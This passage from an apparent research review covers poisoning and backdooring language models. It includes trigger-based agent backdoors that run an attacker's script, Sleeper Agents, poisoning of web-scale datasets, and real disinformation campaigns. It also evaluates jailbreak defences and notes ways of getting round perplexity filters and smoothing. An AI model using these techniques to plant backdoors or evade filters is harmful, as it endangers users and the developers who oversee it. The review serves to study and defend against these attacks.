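The charts also show why "near-constant" is more accurate than "constant". With 250 documents, the rise in perplexity at the end of training was about 240 for the smallest model and at least 400 for the others. With 500 documents, the rise was similar for all four sizes.

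The most direct evidence about clean data comes from the extra models with 600 million and 2 billion weights. The backdoor appeared after about the same number of poisoned documents whether a model trained on half the normal amount of text, the normal amount or double. The toy model of a backdoor roughly predicts this, because clean examples don't change the weight on the trigger. The figure of 420,000 tokens is also consistent with Zhang and colleagues' results, in which 100,000 tokens had no clear effect and a million did.

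### What the number depends on

Souly and colleagues also tested a less destructive behaviour, in which the trigger makes a model switch from English to German. To save computation, they continued training from a published checkpoint of Pythia 6.9B, an open model, saved halfway through its original training. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned texts the model had trained on.

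Packing many poisoned texts into the same training batch made each one less effective. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of training steps to learn a backdoor, however many examples each step contains. When they used fully poisoned batches, the model learned the backdoor from four of them at any of three points in training. Four batches contain about 4,100 texts, so 250 poisoned texts is not a general threshold.

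The fine-tuning experiments gave the same pattern with a more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed. They fitted a formula to the results:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the total number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000, or about 34 out of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit about as well, so the exact numbers matter less than how slowly they grow with the size of the dataset. The "Sure" experiments had shown the same pattern.

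The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, affected the number of poisoned examples needed much more than the amount of clean data did. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and the German behaviour, reaching an 80% success rate took 90 poisoned examples at the lowest learning rate and 20 at a rate 16 times as high. An attacker usually doesn't know the learning rate, so they can't calculate how many poisoned examples will be enough.

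### Does clean training remove a backdoor?

Souly and colleagues continued training the Pythia models they had poisoned to switch to German, using clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate started near 100% and fell slowly. How fast it fell depended on how the poisoned texts had been mixed into the earlier training, but they tested only three mixtures, too few to establish a rule.

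Clean training was more effective in the fine-tuning experiments. When all the poisoned examples came first, the attack's success rate dropped almost to zero after 100,000 clean ones. The toy model doesn't predict this. In a real network, a backdoor probably shares weights with other behaviour, so clean training can damage it even if the trigger never appears.

Training against the unwanted behaviour itself works faster. As a stand-in for safety training, Souly and colleagues taught the German-switching models to answer German questions in English, without showing them the trigger. With GPT-3.5, 100 such examples were enough to reduce the success rate to below 30%. With Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it almost to zero. These were small, artificial versions of post-training, and the researchers say plainly that they haven't demonstrated an attack that survives the real thing. (Hu and colleagues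 later cite the study as showing that such backdoors survive post-training, which overstates its results.)

The best-known evidence that backdoors can last comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). As Souly and colleagues summarise it, the researchers fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to have backdoors that made them, for example, insert vulnerabilities into code. The backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Supervised training on good answers removed the backdoors more effectively than the other safety training methods did, especially from smaller models.

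Zhang and colleagues point out that this isn't a realistic test of poisoning from the web. The backdoors came from large amounts of malicious data in a separate fine-tuning stage between pretraining and safety training, when few outsiders would have access. The study does show that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor that a model has learned thoroughly. It doesn't show whether a small amount of text in the pretraining data could teach a model a backdoor that thoroughly.

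### From web text to a working agent

Hu and colleagues (October 2026) tested this from pretraining through post-training. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. In the main experiments, poison made up 0.1% of the 100 billion pretraining tokens. Three stages of post-training on clean data then turned each model into a command-line agent.

The backdoor makes the agent issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's website. The attacker can replace the script at any time, even after the model is in use, so the same command can serve different purposes.

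Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the poison. Demonstrations imitate a conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. An attacker wouldn't know the developer's chat format, so the researchers used 32 other formats. Declarations state the connection between trigger and command in ordinary text. For example, a note attached to a software change might say that work involving a certain file path now requires the command. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote the documents, which covered 10,000 technical topics.

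They also compared two triggers. One was a rare string that the agent meets in a chat message, log or similar text attached to an unrelated task. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. These are the results after all post-training, averaged over three training runs:

| Trigger | Form of the poison | Measure | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
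| File path | Declarations | Pass@32 | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| File path | Declarations | Pass@1 | 0.7% | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | Declarations | Pass@32 | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Rare string | Declarations | Pass@1 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| File path | Demonstrations | Pass@32 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Rare string | Demonstrations | Pass@32 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The averages combine runs with very different results. With file paths and declarations, Pass@32 for the middle-sized model ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across runs. The largest model was more consistent, at 87.9% to 96.7%.

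Post-training made the backdoor more visible instead of removing it. In the largest model, with file paths and declarations, Pass@32 averaged 30.2% after pretraining and 92.0% after instruction tuning. Hu and colleagues attribute the increase to the model learning the chat format in which it receives requests and issues commands. Pass@32 then changed little after preference training (91.3%) and reinforcement learning (92.7%). The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

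Hu and colleagues think declarations work better because they teach the model something like a fact. Training on clean conversations can replace a habit of responding in a certain way, but nothing in those conversations contradicts the false statement that a certain path requires a certain command. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The declarations came in 50 writing styles and the demonstrations in only 20, so the greater variety may account for some of the difference.

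The comparison between the triggers has a similar problem. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is natural. The rare string appeared in tasks such as checking files or logs, and the researchers excluded requests to download or install anything. File paths may therefore have done better partly because the command suited the request. The tests without a trigger used ordinary shell tasks, not setup requests with a different path, so we can't tell from them how much the type of request contributed. The poison was still necessary, since the clean models never issued the command.

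### Smaller amounts of poison

At 0.1%, the attacker has to supply 100 million tokens. Hu and colleagues also tried much less with their largest model, using declarations and the rare string:

| Share of the data | Tokens of poison | Documents | Pass@32 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | About 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 0.01% | 10 million | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 500,000 | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

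Each row comes from a single training run. The 1.4% is 14 of 1,000 prompts, and the 0.07% is about 22 of 32,000 answers. Without the trigger, the model never issued the command on the same tasks, so the effect is probably real. But the smallest amount of poison worked slightly better than an amount 20 times larger, which suggests that chance differences between runs matter more than the amount at this level.

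With 250 documents, the attack failed completely in all five runs, across all three model sizes. This only partly conflicts with Souly and colleagues' success with 250 documents, because Hu and colleagues' documents were about 200 tokens long. Those 250 documents contained roughly 50,000 tokens, an eighth of the text in the gibberish experiment. Hu and colleagues' 2,500 documents were closer to that experiment in total length, and they did have a small effect on the largest model.

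### Why the number stays constant while success rises with size

Souly and colleagues found that a given number of poisoned documents worked about equally well on models of different sizes, while Hu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often on larger models. Souly and colleagues trained larger models on more clean text, which may have diluted the poison and offset any tendency of larger models to learn more from each example. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so only model size varied. Both results are consistent with larger models learning more from each example, as the experiments on adversarial training and fine-tuning suggest.

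The two studies also measured success differently. Souly and colleagues tested whether a model wrote gibberish directly after pretraining. This is an all-or-nothing outcome, and once the output is random, a stronger backdoor hardly changes the perplexity. Hu and colleagues' agents were tested after three stages of clean training and had to produce an exact command in a format they learned only after pretraining. The smaller models mostly failed, so larger ones had room to do better.

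Hu and colleagues ran a few experiments closer to Souly and colleagues' design, giving larger models more clean text but the same number of poisoned documents. With the rare string and 50,000 poisoned documents, Pass@32 was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. These single runs support neither a constant effect nor a steady rise. The 20.8% may be due to chance, because the middle-sized model averaged only 4.0% in the main experiment with about ten times as many poisoned documents. Researchers would need several runs at each size to learn how the number of poisoned documents required for such a complicated behaviour changes with model size.

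### False medical information

Planting a false fact requires no trigger, which may change how much poisoned text an attacker needs. A rare trigger appears nowhere in the clean text, but accurate pages about vaccines contradict a false statement about them. A larger corpus usually contains more accurate pages, so the attacker might need more false ones. None of these studies tests that directly.

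Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced some of the text in The Pile, a public training dataset, with medical misinformation. According to the paper's supplement, they had GPT-3.5 write 50,000 false articles, averaging 600 tokens each, for less than $100. They first trained models with 1.3 billion weights on data that was 0.5% or 1% misinformation. TechSpot reports that these models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the false articles didn't cover.

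The researchers then tested a smaller amount. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they report that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the answers at this level contained incorrect information, but clean models also make medical mistakes, so the 4.8% increase is a better measure of the poison's effect.

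The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard medical tests. They had not been through post-training, and Alber and colleagues tested them by giving them short phrases about medical topics to continue. The study therefore doesn't show whether misinformation at 0.001% of the data would still affect a finished chatbot. Zhang and colleagues found that false beliefs can last through post-training, but they poisoned a share of the data 100 times as large.

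Alber and colleagues also built a check that compares a model's output with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical terms. It caught 91.9% of harmful passages. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives the check's precision as 81.3%, so nearly one in five passages it flagged was harmless.

### Larger models, harder behaviours and filtered data

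The largest model in any of the pretraining experiments had 13 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the number of poisoned documents needed will stay nearly constant in larger models. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable to their attack, but their largest had only 4 billion weights. They also left out midtraining, a stage many developers now add between pretraining and post-training to train the model on more high-quality text. Midtraining could weaken a backdoor, but none of these studies tested this.

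The behaviours tested were simple too. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that getting models to produce gibberish doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex way of stealing data. Hu and colleagues' command is much closer to a real attack, but it is still a fixed string that the model has to reproduce. They didn't test commands that adapt to the victim's computer, or security flaws tailored to the code an agent is editing.

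In all the pretraining experiments, the researchers mixed the poison directly into the training data, but a real attacker's text would first have to get through the developer's filters. Zhang and colleagues think a perplexity filter might catch their documents full of gibberish, while their documents about products or false facts would probably pass because they read like normal English. Declarations should be even harder to filter out because they look like ordinary technical writing. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) criticises earlier work for not measuring how much poisoned text survives filtering.

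Anthropic argues that attackers were already limited more by the difficulty of getting text into a training dataset than by the number of documents they could write. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could make that page longer.

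## Has training data been poisoned outside the laboratory?

How easily an attacker can get text into a training dataset depends on how developers collect the data. Most of the text comes from crawlers, programs that follow links and save copies of the pages they find. A developer may run its own crawler or download copies from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The developer then removes duplicates and poor-quality pages, adds books, code and other sources, and trains the model on the result.

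An outsider can influence this process without access to the developer's computers, because anyone can publish a website, post on a forum or edit Wikipedia. They can't be sure that a crawler will copy the text before someone removes it, or that the text will get through the developer's filters. But once a crawler has copied a page, correcting or deleting the original doesn't change the copy.

The same page can also reach a model after training. Many chatbots and search engines look up web pages when a user asks a question and add passages from them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A false page can then lead to a false answer without changing the model's weights. This attack, called poisoned retrieval, is an adversarial input from a third party rather than data poisoning, but news reports often call both "poisoning".

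### The cost of poisoning a dataset

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that an attacker could guarantee getting poisoned data into some datasets for very little money. They studied ten image datasets used to train models. Each is only a list of web addresses with captions or names, and everyone who uses it downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses are on expired domains. An attacker can buy such a domain and supply different images to anyone who downloads the dataset afterwards.

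For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images. The researchers tested a smaller attack by replacing 1,000 images in their own copy and training a model on it. They picked images with suitable captions, on domains that would have cost $1,000 in total. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. The researchers also bought six expired domains from each collection and recorded the requests that arrived, without supplying any images. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

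The second attack Carlini and colleagues describe matters more for language models because it targets Wikipedia, and developers train on complete copies of the encyclopedia. Wikipedia publishes these copies twice a month on a predictable schedule. If someone makes a malicious edit just before an article is copied, the edit stays in that copy even if a volunteer undoes it minutes later. The researchers made no edits themselves, but they estimated from 18 months of editing records that 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would get into the copy. For other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

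These estimates leave out bans and limits on how fast a person can edit. At 6.5%, getting 250 poisoned articles into one copy would take about 3,800 edits, and Wikipedia would probably block the attacker long before that. The attacker could much more easily plant a few false statements in chosen articles.

Six of the image collections now come with a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Carlini and colleagues also added an option to the most popular download tool that discards any image whose hash doesn't match. This check stops the attack but also discards many harmless images. In one collection, 2.9 million of the original 3.3 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their hashes. Three collections released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

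For Wikipedia, "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" proposes copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back so that volunteers have time to undo bad edits. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits undone in time from 50% to 90%. The researchers told Wikipedia about the problem, but the paper doesn't report any change to how the copies are made. Neither kind of fix works for Common Crawl, which has no trusted original to compare a page with and no editors to undo changes.

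Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used the first attack. They searched two image collections for domains that had changed hands and now supplied different images. They found only one, whose new owner showed advertisements. They checked only a sample of the altered domains in the larger collection, so they could have missed a small attack.

### Campaigns against AI in 2026

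Two groups of activists began trying to poison AI models in January 2026. One is Poison Fountain, which gives website owners links to hide in their pages. The links lead crawlers to a nearly endless supply of code containing errors. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes the project's aim: "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". A source told The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies. Landymore reports no measured effect and says it is unclear how many sites would take part.

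Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor stays nearly constant as models grow. Their finding is about backdoors, so it probably doesn't help a project that spreads faulty code without a trigger. If the code damaged a model's programming ability in general, the developer's ordinary programming tests would probably reveal it. Developers can also get samples of the code as easily as website owners can, and use them to build a filter.

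The other campaign is a Reddit community called r/poisonai, whose members post absurd false news in the hope that AI systems will repeat it. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* puts its membership at 45,000 and describes its aim as showing how readily AI models present false information as fact. The community can show this without changing a model's weights. Its best-known success, in June 2026, is a useful case for working out whether a false answer came from training or retrieval.

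### The false report of President Trump's death

In late June, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes a short summary above the search results, displayed a false claim that President Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* records that the summary cited an invented story on a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. The invented story resembled a running joke on r/poisonai about Vice President Vance.

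Accounts of what happened inside the system differ. Gray (2026), in *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems*, writes that the language model "absorbed" the story. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, refers to "poisoned training or input data", which covers both possibilities. These checks could separate them:

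| Check | If the system retrieved the story | If training changed the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the dates | The error can appear as soon as a search finds the page | The error appears only in models trained after the page existed |
| Ask the same model with search turned off | The error disappears | The error remains |
| Remove the page from the search results | The error disappears | The error remains |

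The dates alone make it very unlikely that the model learned the story in training. The story was at most 18 days old on 25 June, the date the AI Incident Database gives for the incident, and developers usually take months to train and release a model. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, lists models from other companies that DuckDuckGo uses, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It isn't clear which model wrote the answer, but gpt-oss-120b cannot have learned the story in training because OpenAI published its weights in 2025.

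The way Search Assist works also points to retrieval. According to DuckDuckGo, the feature scans the web for relevant content and generates an answer from the sources it cites. The company said someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist, and it quickly fixed the result. The quick fix is weaker evidence for retrieval, because a company can also block an answer without finding out where it came from.

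Neither Dellinger nor Tom's Guide describes a test of the same models with search turned off, though this would be easy for the models with public weights. If a model produced the story without search, researchers would still need to rule out hallucination. The best control would be a model trained on the same data without the false pages, like the clean models in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

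The posts could still enter a later model's training data. That data would also contain the news reports about the hoax and a great deal of accurate text about the president, so the model would not learn from the false version alone.

Companies use the same route to advertise. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that peptide sellers flooded a biohacking forum on Reddit with posts to influence AI search answers.

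### The Pravda network

The most widely discussed case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites. The sites mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots rather than human readers, a practice the group called "LLM grooming".

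A month later, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit of ten leading chatbots. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, report that the chatbots repeated false claims from the network in 33% of answers, and that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. As evidence of intent, they quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference that spreading Russian narratives could change AI worldwide.

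Sadeghi and Blachez describe the network as infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots. Later accounts went further, including the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, which cites the same audit but states that the articles enter the models' training data. The 33% figure doesn't establish this, because a chatbot could produce the same answers by searching the web.

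*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study, disputes how much the audit shows. It criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its rules for classifying answers. It also objects that NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to get around safety filters and counted some answers that identified a claim as disinformation. In April 2025 the researchers gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, running each prompt four times in Britain and four times in Switzerland, which produced 416 answers.

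Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), only four of which used them to support the claim. All 34 came from ten prompts about narrow claims, five of them taken from NewsGuard. None of the 96 answers to the three prompts about widely debunked claims cited a Pravda site. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite these sites when they find little else on a subject, a situation called a data void.

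That explanation fits the citations well, but it doesn't rule out deliberate manipulation. Someone who publishes millions of articles can fill a data void on purpose, or create one by inventing a subject that no reliable outlet has covered. The study also can't show whether the models' weights had changed, because the researchers used the chatbots' ordinary websites, where any effect of training was mixed with the effect of search. False text in training data should also have the most influence on obscure subjects, where there is less accurate text to contradict it.

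Nearly all the citations came from Copilot, which would mean that close to a third of its 104 answers cited a Pravda site. Copilot and ChatGPT both used OpenAI's models, so the difference between them probably lies in retrieval, that is, in how each product searches the web and chooses sources.

Larger studies have since given mixed results. The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження: ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). The false claims in this study came from a different source, a Russian front organisation under EU sanctions. About one in six answers supported or amplified the claims, another 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them. Demos attributes the problem to "RAG poisoning", its term for placing false material where search-connected chatbots will find and trust it.

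In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less often than earlier work suggested. The rate was lower for general questions about Ukraine than for questions about specific Kremlin narratives. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro argue that earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they used too few questions. The choice of questions also matters, because the highest rates came from questions about obscure claims, which most users probably don't ask about.

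The Pravda network publishes enough text that it could conceivably affect a model's weights. If its articles average 500 tokens, a year's output is 1.8 billion tokens, or 0.012% of a 15-trillion-token dataset. Alber and colleagues saw an effect at 0.001%, although they concentrated the false text on one subject and tested small models without post-training. Much of the network's output is copied, so removing duplicates could reduce its share considerably.

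Other governments have tried similar methods. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a fake American think tank whose website published more than half a million words in nine days. An advertising firm built it with Israeli government money, according to a researcher at the Quincy Institute. The article warns that such text becomes training data for models, but gives no evidence that this has happened.

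### Why a successful backdoor might go unreported

People publish text to manipulate AI systems, and search-connected systems sometimes repeat it. None of these cases is evidence that the text changed a commercial model's weights. These are also the cases outsiders were most likely to notice, since anyone could ask DuckDuckGo about the president or a chatbot about Ukraine, and r/poisonai's members wanted publicity. A backdoor would be harder to notice, because it stays hidden until its trigger appears and whoever planted it has good reason to keep it secret.

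A victim who saw the attack might still not recognise it. Hu and colleagues' rare-string backdoor seldom worked on any single attempt, so someone who repeated the request would almost certainly see normal behaviour and might dismiss the first result as an ordinary mistake. A victim who did investigate would probably start with what the agent had just read, which could be harmless.

The developer would then have to find the poisoned documents among trillions of tokens, possibly long after the original pages had disappeared. A developer that found them might not publish the finding, because publication could damage its reputation or help other attackers. The lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that no attack has succeeded, though it gives no reason to think that one has.

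Carlini and colleagues could check the image collections for tampering because the collections were public and the team had older versions to compare them with. Outsiders can't do the same for most commercial language models, whose developers keep their training data private.

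## How well do filters and adversarial training stop adversarial inputs?

A developer can screen a prompt before the model reads it, train the model to resist attacks, or check an answer before it reaches the user. Each of these defences can also block harmless requests, and a system that refused everything would stop every attack but answer no harmless requests. The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to refusals.

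### Perplexity filters

The suffixes that greedy coordinate gradient finds are mostly gibberish, so a defender can look for improbable text. A perplexity filter computes a language model's average loss over the tokens of a prompt and blocks the prompt if the average is above a threshold.

Suppose a request has 20 tokens with an average loss of 3, and an attacker adds a 20-token suffix with an average loss of 9. The average over all 40 tokens is 6, a perplexity of about 400, so a filter that blocks prompts with a perplexity above 150 would block this one. If the attacker pads the request to 200 ordinary tokens, the average falls to about 3.5, a perplexity of about 35, and the same suffix gets through. A windowed filter checks short stretches of text separately, so it would still catch the suffix, where the perplexity is about 8,000.

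Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a plain perplexity filter and a windowed one, which checked ten tokens at a time, on five open models with about 7 billion weights. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of harmful requests without suffixes. The plain filter missed at most 1% of the attacks on any model, and the windowed filter missed none. But the plain filter also flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%.

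When attacks are rare, most of the prompts that the windowed filter flags are harmless. If 100 of 100,000 prompts contain an adversarial suffix, the filter catches all 100 but also flags about 8,900 harmless prompts, so only about one flagged prompt in 90 is an attack. Jain and colleagues suggest passing flagged prompts to another defence instead of discarding them.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, found that false positives were a serious problem for a filter that used only a perplexity threshold. They trained a small classifier on each prompt's perplexity and length, which removed most of the false positives and still caught most attacks. Length helps because perplexity is averaged over the prompt's tokens, so a few odd tokens raise it much more in a short prompt than in a long one.

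Fluent triggers are much harder to catch. Jain and colleagues tried to produce some by adding a perplexity term to the search. With 20-token suffixes, the search struggled to find text that was both fluent and effective. With 10-token suffixes, the attack worked 52% of the time before filtering, and 32% of the suffixes got past the windowed filter. They attributed the filter's success partly to the weak search methods of 2023. BEAST has since made fluent triggers easier to find by building them from probable tokens. An attacker can also write a jailbreak by hand or have another language model write it. If the added text has the same average loss as an ordinary request, no threshold can separate the two. Lowering the threshold would mainly block more code, tables and unusual but harmless writing.

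### Random changes and erased tokens

Gibberish suffixes are also fragile, because the search chose each token to work with the others. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses this weakness in a defence based on random smoothing:

1. Make several copies of the prompt and change a fixed percentage of the characters in each at random.
2. Run the model on every copy and judge whether each answer is a refusal or a successful jailbreak.
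3. Take a majority vote and return an answer that agrees with the majority.

Robey and colleagues can calculate how often this works if they assume that the attack fails whenever at least k characters of the suffix change. Suppose the suffix has 100 characters, k is 8, and each character has a 10% chance of changing. A single copy then disables the attack about 79% of the time. With 11 copies, the vote goes the right way if at least six are safe, which has a probability of

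Σ C(11, t) · 0.79ᵗ · 0.21¹¹⁻ᵗ ≈ 0.99

where t runs from 6 to 11. In the paper's experiments, the method reduced the success rate of greedy coordinate gradient to below 1% on several chatbots.

The defender has to generate 11 answers instead of one, and random typing errors can make answers to harmless questions worse. The guarantee also depends on the assumption about k. A jailbreak in plain language usually still makes sense with a tenth of its letters changed. An attacker who knows about the defence can apply random changes while searching for a suffix and keep only the suffixes that still work.

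*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents erase-and-check, which gives a stronger guarantee. The method runs a safety filter, a model that labels prompts harmful or harmless, on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to 20. If the filter labels any version harmful, the method blocks the prompt. When an attacker has added a suffix of up to 20 tokens to a request, one of the 21 versions is the original request. The method therefore blocks the attack whenever the filter would have labelled the request alone harmful, whatever the suffix.

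With Llama 2 as the filter, the guarantee covered 92% of harmful requests, and the procedure labelled 94% of harmless ones correctly. It becomes much more expensive if the attacker can add tokens elsewhere. These are the numbers of checks for a 100-token prompt, including the attacker's tokens:

| What the attacker may add | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| A suffix of up to 20 tokens | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens, anywhere | 1,811 |
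| Up to 20 separate tokens, anywhere | About 7 × 10²⁰ |

For the block, the defender has to try every length and starting point. A block of i tokens can start in 101 − i places, so lengths from 1 to 20 require 1,810 checks, plus one of the whole prompt. Extra checks also cause more false positives. If each had an independent 0.3% chance of flagging a harmless prompt, 21 checks would flag 6% of such prompts and 1,811 would flag nearly all of them. Real checks are not independent, since the versions overlap heavily, but false positives still increase with the number of checks. The guarantee also doesn't apply if the attacker rewrites the request instead of adding to it.

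### Adversarial training

Filters leave the model itself unchanged. Adversarial training changes the weights, θ, by solving one optimisation problem inside another:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

For a chatbot, x can be a harmful request, y a refusal and δ the attacker's change. The inner problem is to find the change that makes refusal least likely, and the outer problem is to adjust the weights so that refusal is likely despite that change.

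A useful attack on an image classifier takes only one to five gradient computations, so developers can create new attacks throughout training. Jain and colleagues estimate that greedy coordinate gradient takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation. At 256,000 loss evaluations per suffix, new attacks on 1,000 requests would take 256 million evaluations, and the suffixes would become outdated as training changed the model's weights.

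*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduces R2D2, a way to train on token attacks that takes less compute. It keeps a pool of suffixes and improves them a little at a time while the model trains, instead of starting each search from scratch. The resulting 7-billion-weight model complied in about 6% of greedy coordinate gradient attacks, but it scored about 6 out of 10 on a general conversation test, compared with 7.3 for Zephyr, a chatbot built from the same base model. Zephyr also had preference training, so the defence may not account for the whole difference.

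Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, attack the embeddings instead of searching over tokens. Embeddings can change smoothly, so a few gradient steps are enough for each example. The changed embeddings generally match no real text, but training on them also made several open models more resistant to attacks made of real tokens. However, some adversarially trained models showed over-refusal, rejecting harmless requests whose wording resembled the harmful ones they had trained on.

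Latent adversarial training applies the attack further inside the model, to the activations between layers. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) search for changes to the activations that produce a harmful answer, then train the model to refuse despite them. The idea is that many different prompts may lead to similar activations, so one change to the activations can represent many prompts. The method outperformed R2D2 with far less computation.

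None of these methods protects a model from every attack. The attacks on embeddings and activations used in training normally have a size limit, and a real prompt can move the activations beyond it. Howe and colleagues' classifiers, which were trained on adversarial suffixes, still had trouble with adversarial tokens at the start of the text. Training for too long can also undo some of the gain, as happens with robust overfitting in image classifiers.

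### A theorem about harmful prompts

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that training cannot make a model safe from every prompt unless it removes the unwanted behaviour completely. They treat the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is the rest, and α is the weight of the bad component before anyone has typed anything. A prompt shifts the weights according to Bayes' rule. If each sentence is typical of P₋ and provides an average of β units of evidence for it, the odds of the bad component after n sentences are roughly

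(α / (1 − α)) · exp(βn)

With α at 0.001 and β at 1, the bad component has about half the weight after seven sentences and 96% after ten. If safety training reduces α to 0.000001, the attacker needs only about seven more sentences. The required length grows with the logarithm of 1/α, so reducing a behaviour a thousandfold makes the prompt longer, but only an α of zero would make the attack impossible.

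The proof assumes that the bad component behaves badly enough on its own, that the two components remain distinguishable however long the text becomes, and that the attacker has room for a long enough prompt. The second assumption may fail for a model that has learned to refuse when a user writes harmful text, because such text then provides little evidence for the bad component. The theorem also doesn't give a practical way to find the prompt.

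It also concerns the model alone. A separate classifier can block a prompt or an answer even if the model would have complied.

### Separate classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that Anthropic built using a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. Anthropic used language models to generate many example requests and answers from this list, including translations and versions in the style of known jailbreaks, and trained the classifiers on them. One classifier checks the prompt, and another scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

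People spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version, and nobody found a universal jailbreak that extracted detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. In this research, a universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most harmful requests in some area. But the early version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In automated tests of a later version, 4.4% of jailbreak attempts succeeded, compared with 86% against the unprotected model. The later version refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and needed 23.7% more computation. When Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public, four people got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

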